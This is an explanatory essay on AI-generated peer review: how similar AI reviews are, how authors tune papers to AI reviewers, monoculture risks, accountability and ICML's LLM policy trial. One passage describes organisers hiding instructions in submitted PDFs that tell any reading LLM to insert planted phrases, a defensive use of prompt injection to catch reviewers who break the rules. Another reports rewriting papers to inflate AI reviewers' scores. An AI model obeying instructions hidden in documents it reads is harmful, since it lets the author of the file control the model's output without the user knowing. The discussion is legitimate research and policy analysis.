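Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that current AI systems should not write reviews, partly because the reviews are too alike. To measure similarity, they used software to turn each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then compared the lists. Two identical reviews score 1.

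For 60 papers from ICLR 2026, AI reviews were more alike than human reviews. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 for people and 0.882 for AI. The gap was wider for reviews of different papers, at 0.470 for people, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers included a stock phrase asking how the method handles something, and no phrase was nearly that common in the human reviews.

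The difference grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in the reviews, so the models' standard ways of summarising a paper don't explain it. Similar wording could still exaggerate how far the reviewers agreed on substance.

The same study also examined all 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, about 21% of which a detection program had labelled as fully AI-generated. The AI reviews were again more alike across papers, but only slightly, with a similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. The difference may be small because many people produced the AI reviews, using different models and instructions. If so, a conference would get less varied reviews from one official model than from reviewers who quietly use AI on their own.

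The scores followed a similar pattern in the tests with AI reviewers, where AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers at ICLR also agree weakly, so the second figure is less bad than it looks. For the 2027 conference, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of two others'. The more notable result is that the models' scores had so much in common that human scores didn't share.

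Baumann and colleagues tested how well average human and AI review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one was 0.822 for the human scores and 0.710 for the AI scores. It would be 0.5 for scores that carried no information.

Baumann and colleagues present this gap as a practical drawback of having similar judges, but some of it has a simpler explanation. Only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of two or three scores predicts better than a single score. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that seemed machine-written. The evidence that the AI scores were less useful to this conference is therefore stronger than the evidence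 for why.

### When authors write for one reader

If the same model reviews every paper, authors have a strong reason to learn what it scores highly, and they can test their drafts on it. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model papers with an AI review of each, and had it rewrite them without adding new research. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, and the papers became more like each other.

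Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, changed only the presentation of papers, keeping the methods, results, figures and proofs the same. Repeated revision in response to AI feedback raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. A clearer paper could reasonably score higher, since clarity is often one of the criteria, but ordinary polishing didn't explain the gain. Presenting a paper's strengths more prominently worked better than trying to answer criticisms. The three models tested are older than the current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

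In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite 504 ICLR papers to sound more or less confident while keeping their claims and evidence the same. For example, a method that "poses" a challenge in one version "appears" to pose one in another. The model also produced versions with features typical of native or non-native English, without adding grammatical mistakes.

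The AI reviewers consistently preferred confident papers. Whether the style was native or non-native had a much smaller effect, which varied by model. This is encouraging for authors who write in a second language, though they may also have learned to write more cautiously, which could count against them.

The confidence result may partly reflect a penalty for excessive caution. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. Human reviewers might also tire of a paper that qualified everything, and earlier studies have found that writing style influences people. But when a conference has many reviewers, authors have no single known set of preferences to write for. With a single model, a successful style could spread quickly, and authors who declined to overstate their confidence would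 lose places to those who overstated it.

### The same mistake everywhere

Cortes and Lawrence gave an early warning about making reviewers more consistent. Since any process will make some errors, they asked whether it is better to make the same ones every time. Variation between reviewers could stop a conference from repeatedly rejecting one type of paper.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when several employers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of the people they hire can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

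A small example shows how this can happen. Two journals take turns choosing one paper each from a set of three, only one of which is good. The table gives the chance that each kind of judge ranks the good paper first, second or third.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Each journal's own editors | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If both journals use the model, they take its top two papers, so one of them publishes the good paper 80% of the time. If both rely on their own editors, the first journal finds it 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second journal's editors choose between the good paper and one poor one, and are right 62.5% of the time. Although the editors are worse judges than the model, one of the two journals publishes the good paper about 81% of the time (50% + 50% × 62.5%), because the second journal gets a fresh opinion.

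If each journal is equally likely to choose first, a journal whose rival uses editors can raise its chance of getting the good paper from 40.6% to 47.5% by adopting the model. If the rival already uses the model, adopting it raises the chance from 37.5% to 40%. Both journals therefore have a reason to switch, but once both do, each has a 40% chance instead of 40.6%, and neither can improve its chance by going back to editors alone. The loss is small and would disappear if the model were slightly better, so the harm from similarity between judges doesn't always outweigh a gain in accuracy.

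In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision by one organisation is not usually a serious moral wrong in itself, because the person who is turned down can try elsewhere. Arbitrariness becomes a serious wrong when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, and an arbitrary feature of the system shuts somebody out of a whole range of opportunities.

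Researchers rely heavily on being able to submit a rejected paper to another journal. Other journals eventually published most of the manuscripts that three leading medical journals rejected in 2003 and 2004. Suppose an author can send a good paper to three journals, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of good papers. If their errors are independent, only 2.7% of good papers fail at all three. If all three journals instead use one model that wrongly rejects 20% of good papers and always gives the same paper the same verdict, 20% fail at all three. Each journal then rejects fewer good papers than before, but about seven times as many go unpublished.

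The same calculation also shows an advantage of consistency. If each of the three journals independently accepts 30% of bad papers, 66% of bad papers will get into at least one of them. If all three use the same model and it accepts 20% of bad papers, only 20% will get in. Whether a field should accept this trade-off depends on whether it is worse to lose good papers or to publish bad ones, which may differ between a speculative branch of mathematics and a field whose results guide medical treatment.

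These examples assume that papers really are good or bad. When accepting and rejecting a paper are both defensible, a shared model can narrow a field without making any errors. Suppose the model slightly prefers papers that fully answer small questions to papers that open large ones. Some human reviewers would share that preference and others wouldn't, so both kinds of paper would get published. If one model made every decision, papers that open large questions would keep losing close decisions, and measuring the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem.

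There is little direct evidence on how far any of this would happen in practice. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, examined around 20 papers on AI-generated reviews and found none that tested their effects in a normal review cycle, where authors have to answer every comment.

### Varied models, lotteries and human bias

An obvious alternative is to use several different models, which works well for finding definite faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best system caught 71, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak did not count false alarms, and pooling every system's complaints would presumably have produced more of them.

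Using different models helps less with scoring papers than with finding errors in them. Only one model needs to detect an error for it to be reported, but averaging scores improves accuracy only if the models' scoring errors partly cancel out. The eight models in Mueller's study came from different families and were still worth no more than three people. Some differences don't help at all. For example, four models that differ mainly in strictness could accept different numbers of papers while ranking them in the same order.

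Using several models may make it harder to tailor a text to all of them. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) studied programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. Programs that ranked existing papers similarly barely agreed on which small wording changes improved a paper. But even adding a space could shift the scores, so some of the disagreement may have been noise. The paper also cites evidence that more extensive rewriting can raise scores from models the writer never tested it on.

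Another possibility, which Creel and Hellman favour, is to add randomness on purpose. Three conferences using the same model could each draw lots among the borderline papers and accept half of them. Each of those papers would then have a 7 in 8 chance of getting into at least one conference, whereas under a fixed cut-off a paper just below the line would fail at all three. A lottery treats like cases alike by giving them the same chance, but it doesn't identify which papers are better. Neither a lottery nor the small differences between runs of the model can help a good paper get in if the model has placed it far below the borderline.

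Defenders of AI review can also reply that human reviewers were never fully independent. Reviewers in one field often share teachers, fashions and a respect for famous institutions, and they may all reject an unorthodox author even when no AI is involved. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, Mueller's comparison implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.15 for people. Eight human reviewers would be worth four or five independent ones, compared with 2.6 for eight model reviewers.

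A bias in one model may also be easier to correct than the same bias in thousands of reviewers. Researchers can test for it with altered copies of a paper, and a successful correction applies to every later submission, at least until the supplier releases a new version. But to find out which kinds of weakness a model misses, they need someone else to review the same papers. Mueller could count the missed weaknesses only because people had also reviewed those papers. A conference that stopped asking people for reviews would also stop collecting evidence of what its model overlooked.

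## Which parts of such a task can be delegated, and who answers for the result?

A conference can give some of the work of reviewing a paper to software and leave the rest to people. Suppose a submission claims that a new training method cuts computing costs by 30%. A person or a program has to do five things before the conference decides on the paper.

| Step | Can anyone check the output? | Who could check it? | What a mistake costs |
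|---|---|---|---|
| Format and references | Yes, nearly always | An assistant or the authors, in minutes | A wrongful rejection, which is easy to reverse |
| Search for errors | Yes for a reported error, no for a missed one | A specialist, in minutes or days | A false alarm can sink a sound paper, and a missed error misleads readers |
| Relation to earlier work | Partly | Somebody who knows the field | A new result looks old, or an old one looks new |
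| Weighing of merits | No, apart from the facts behind it | Nobody, though others can give their own view | One kind of good work may keep losing |
| Final choice | Only whether the committee followed its rules | Senior chairs, or whoever hears an appeal | A lost place, and perhaps a lost job |

Baumann and colleagues consider AI suitable for finding formatting errors and invented references because people can quickly confirm the results, for example by looking up a reference. Screening for AI-written text happens at the same stage but is harder to check. NeurIPS found that Pangram, a detection program, gave 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track a score of 100% AI. Audits put the program's false positive rate below 0.1%, so we would expect at most about one false alarm among 969 papers. But an author whose paper was wrongly flagged would find it very hard to prove.

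When a program checks papers for errors, the difficulty is the errors it misses. If it reports that a paper's 30% saving comes from running the old method on slower hardware, a reviewer can check this against the page. But if it reports nothing, the reviewer can't tell from that whether the paper is sound. A conference can estimate how many errors a program misses by planting some, as *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) did by inserting logical contradictions into conference papers.

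Human reviewers also miss many errors. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, cite an experiment in which medical reviewers found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. This makes a first pass by a machine attractive. A person would still need to confirm each error before it counts against the paper, because current error-detection tools have false positive rates as high as 35%, according to Baumann and colleagues.

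A reviewer can open and read the papers that a search for earlier work finds, but must use judgement to decide whether an earlier 20% saving makes a 30% saving unoriginal. A search can also expose the submission, so the NeurIPS handbook forbids reviewers from sharing anything about it with unsanctioned LLMs.

Once the reviewers agree that the saving is real and new, they still have to decide how much it matters. A program can draft an answer, but nobody can mark it right or wrong. The final choice also depends on the needs of the conference, such as how many papers it wants. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models judged 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them and the other two accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter.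 The models had no target acceptance rate, and all six are now old. A quota would set the number of acceptances, but somebody would still have to decide what the conference wants from the papers it accepts.

The steps also affect each other. A reviewer who reads a model's summary may never notice a weakness that the summary left out. Authors adapt to automated review too. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even tools that only report which checks a paper passed will encourage more work that passes them. Authors may then neglect work that earns no credit, such as better theory or exploratory research.

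The safest use may be to show the output only to authors, who can ignore it. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers, which nobody else could see. A false alarm wastes some of the author's time but doesn't get the paper rejected.

### Does somebody have to answer for a verdict?

It doesn't matter who finds a gap in a proof, because the author can check the gap for themselves. But when a reviewer thinks a paper's idea is too modest, nobody can demonstrate that to the author. If the author asks why they should accept the verdict, the conference can only point to who decided, what procedure they followed and what reasons they gave.

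On this argument, a model's verdict has little standing until someone with authority adopts it. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay about reviewers' use of LLMs, similarly claims that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to its source. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also want people to take full responsibility for any text an LLM produces, and think the legitimacy of AI-assisted review depends on governance as much as on technical ability.

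One reply is that human editors often give inadequate reasons too. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026), a journal editor may have to read 10 or 20 papers a day. At 20 papers, an eight-hour day leaves 24 minutes for each. NeurIPS acknowledges that authors sometimes feel its area chairs' feedback lacks synthesis. An author who has waited months for two vague sentences might well prefer a detailed machine review on the same day, especially since King and Worthington found that a leading model's reviews were better argued and contained fewer false claims than those of well-paid experts.

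This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human verdicts deserve respect because of the reasons that come with them. But authors can want a machine's comments without accepting its verdict. Lemberger and colleagues surveyed researchers who had compared AI reviews with human ones, and found that they overwhelmingly preferred to use AI to check their own work before submission rather than to replace reviewers. If some authors agreed to let a model decide in return for a quick answer, this would also affect authors who had not agreed, because they would be competing for the same places.

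Naming a person as responsible for the decision is not enough either, because an editor who approves 20 machine verdicts a day without opening the papers is only formally accountable. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study in which even very experienced radiologists changed correct diagnoses to incorrect ones because of an AI system's suggestions. As one remedy, Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss giving reviewers information instead of a recommendation, so that reviewers have to reach their own conclusion.

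Still, the argument doesn't require a person to decide every case. In a lottery, nobody chooses the winners, and there is no reason why one entrant won and another lost. People can accept the result if an institution adopted the lottery openly and answers for that decision. Could a conference adopt a model in the same way?

In principle it could, but people can know less beforehand about how a model will judge than about a fair draw, where everyone can work out their chances. Nobody can list all of a model's preferences when it judges papers, and it may repeat the same mistake on every paper of a certain kind. The conference would answer for preferences it didn't choose and might not know about. It could reduce this problem by publishing the model version and instructions, as Baumann and colleagues recommend, and by letting authors appeal to a person who can reverse the verdict.

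Turner describes a compromise that King and Worthington suggest. A journal would publish an official review prompt, and authors would submit the AI review it produces with a letter explaining where they disagree. An editor would read both alongside a second AI review from a private prompt, call in human reviewers for hard cases, and make the decision. Authors would get fast, detailed comments, and a named person would still answer for the decision.

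### Two policies at ICML

ICML divided its 2026 reviewers between two policies, quoted in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews. It did not allow "delegation of judgement and critique", which included asking a model to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or outline the review. Reviewers were fully responsible for the content of their reviews under both policies.

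This line differs slightly from the one between what people can check and what they can't. A weakness that a model finds may be easy to confirm, but the permissive policy didn't let reviewers ask a model for weaknesses. One argument for the stricter rule is that a ready-made list of weaknesses may steer a reviewer's attention even if every item is correct.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of the other 16,877 papers to the conservative policy and compared them with the rest. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better, but adjusting for length halved the difference.

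A second comparison used 940 papers, each with some reviewers randomly assigned to one policy and some to the other. The scores were again almost identical, and this time the area chairs' ratings showed no difference in quality.

These results are good evidence that the policy didn't make reviewers harsher or more generous. A rough 95% interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from 1.7 percentage points lower under the ban to 2.7 points higher. But equal acceptance rates don't show that the same papers would have been accepted under both policies. If the permissive policy had caused 100 papers to be accepted and 100 others to be rejected, the rate would not have changed. The trial also compared two sets of rules, not reviewers who used LLMs with reviewers who didn't, and some reviewers ignored the rules.

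Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process ended. Of those who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% (165 of 732) reported using an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited. The policies therefore changed behaviour, but mostly for tasks such as polishing text and understanding papers. The trial provides little evidence about what would happen if reviewers delegated their judgement.

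The survey had 1,486 respondents, including some area chairs, from a committee of nearly 20,000. It excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught breaking the rules on LLM use. Its figures could be too high or too low. Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or unclear boundaries. For example, the permissive policy didn't mention checking technical correctness, and 40.7% of the reviewers under it had used an LLM for that.

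The conference caught a much smaller share of reviewers breaking the ban than admitted to it in the survey. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid instructions in each PDF, telling any LLM that read it to include two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match. The organisers found 795 offending reviews by 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The method was easy to evade and mainly caught people who pasted a model's output directly into the form.

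Those penalties depended on many reviewers also being authors. A 2026 NeurIPS pilot relies on the same fact, withholding the reviews of area chairs' own papers until they finish their assigned summaries of other people's. Neither sanction would affect a model, so an institution that delegates a judgement to one has to hold the person who used it responsible or accept responsibility itself.

Most respondents to the ICML survey favoured roughly the same limits as the permissive policy. They were most willing to let reviewers use LLMs for editing, understanding papers and finding related work, and much less willing to let LLMs assess originality and significance. Just over half (53.9%) supported trials of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, including 31.7% who wanted them only for authors who opted in. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers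 did not support official AI reviews. The questions were different, so we can't tell whether opinion has shifted.

### Experiments at NeurIPS and EMNLP

NeurIPS's 2026 experiment comes closer to testing actual assistance. For each paper, it randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work alone, use an LLM freely, or use one with structured guidance. The conference supplies the LLM and records every exchange, so researchers won't rely on reviewers' memories of what they delegated. Area chairs will rate the reviews, which measures how good the reviews seem to an experienced reader but not whether their criticisms are true.

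EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have replied to the human reviewers. The authors then say how accurate and relevant the AI reviews were. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) tells participants that taking part will not affect decisions. This protects authors from the system's mistakes, but it also means the experiment can't show how AI reviews affect decisions.

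Both experiments were still under way in September 2026, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues, so ICML's is the only one of the three with results.

### Drawing lots among borderline applications

If reviewers can't say which of two good proposals is better, a funder can stop asking them to. The Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots for some borderline applications since 2021. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2022) describe its method in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*:

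1. Reviewers score the proposals as usual.
2. A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank, with a range of plausible ranks around it. The model allows for some reviewers being harsher than others.
3. The funder finds the rank at which the money would run out.
4. It funds proposals whose whole range is above that line and rejects those whose whole range is below it.
5. Where the range crosses the line, it can draw lots.

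Suppose a funder can support 20 proposals out of 100. If 12 are clearly above the funding line and 24 are too close to rank, eight grants remain for those 24, and each proposal has a one in three chance.

Drawing lots between borderline proposals discards some of the information in reviewers' scores. Erosheva and colleagues found that the average score from three NIH reviewers has a reliability of 0.61. At that reliability, if scores follow a bell curve and two proposals' averages are 0.4 standard deviations apart, the whole pool of qualified reviewers would also favour the higher-scoring proposal about 64% of the time. A draw would pick the pool's favourite 50% of the time. A funder that cares only about matching expert opinion should therefore follow the scores, even when they are close.

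The case for the lottery has to rest on other grounds. Telling an applicant that they lost a draw may be more honest than implying that a tiny difference in scores reflected the quality of their idea. A lottery also stops reviewers' shared preferences from deciding every close case the same way.

There is some evidence that applicants accept the use of a lottery to allocate research grants. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses one for its Explorer Grants, which fund potentially transformative research. A panel decides which proposals qualify, and all of those enter the draw. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed the scheme's applicants and received 126 replies (a 39% response rate). Of the respondents, 63% found random allocation acceptable for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported it for other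 kinds of grant, and 37% opposed it. Support was higher among applicants who had won funding than among those who had not, and most respondents said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

The survey couldn't show whether a lottery funds better or worse research. Testing that would require a measure of good research, which brings back the problem of proxies. A lottery also automates very little of the work, because people still have to decide which proposals are good enough to enter it.

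### Publishing the weights

A conference could decide in advance how much each criterion counts and publish the weights. People would still rate each paper on each criterion, and a program would do only the arithmetic. The organisers would choose the weights and have to defend them, whereas Gouk and Shah's rule at AAAI learned its weights from reviewers' habits.

Take the two fictional papers from earlier, one deserving 8 for quality and 4 for originality, and the other 5 and 9. If quality has a weight of $w$ and originality has the rest, their totals are

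$$B = 8w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 4w, \qquad C = 5w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 4w$$

The totals are equal when $w$ is 0.625. B wins if quality counts for more than 62.5% of the total, and C wins if it counts for less. An author can see which choice decided the outcome, and can challenge a rating, the arithmetic or the weights separately. This doesn't require treating 62.5% as the correct weight for quality.

This design also has weaknesses. A reviewer who knows the weights can adjust the ratings to get the total they want. Authors can concentrate on the criteria with the most weight. A simple total lets high originality offset a fatal flaw, so the rule would need a minimum score for soundness.

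The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) avoids part of the problem by separating judgements about significance from the decision to accept a paper. It gives accepted papers "certifications" for qualities such as broad significance, which reviewers recommend but editors are responsible for. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that TMLR is introducing an AI reviewer, but only to assess soundness. Its editors can therefore use AI for the part of the work that people can most easily check, without using it to decide what the field should value.

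### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

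Most of the systems described so far fall outside the article because people make the final decision. AAAI's AI reviews gave no recommendation, and Texas is outside the EU. However, the article can still apply to a decision that a person has signed. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that their involvement must be more than a token gesture. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. A journal that rejected every paper below a model's cut-off would be in much the same position, even if an editor signed the rejection letters.

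The article also applies only to decisions that significantly affect an individual. An exam grade that decides a university place would very probably qualify. The same court ruled in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. A refused grant might qualify if somebody's job depended on it. A rejected conference paper is harder to classify, because acceptance at a leading conference can change a career but the author can submit the paper elsewhere.

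A conference might ask every author to consent to automated decisions. But consent counts only if it is freely given, which is doubtful when authors who refuse cannot submit.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Exam boards in England still can't use AI as the sole marker, because Ofqual's rules forbid it.

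Where Article 22 applies, it lets an author or a candidate contest a decision with a person, but it sets no standard for deciding who is right. A person reviewing a disputed essay mark or a close rejection can correct clear errors, but beyond that they can only give their own verdict and take responsibility for it.
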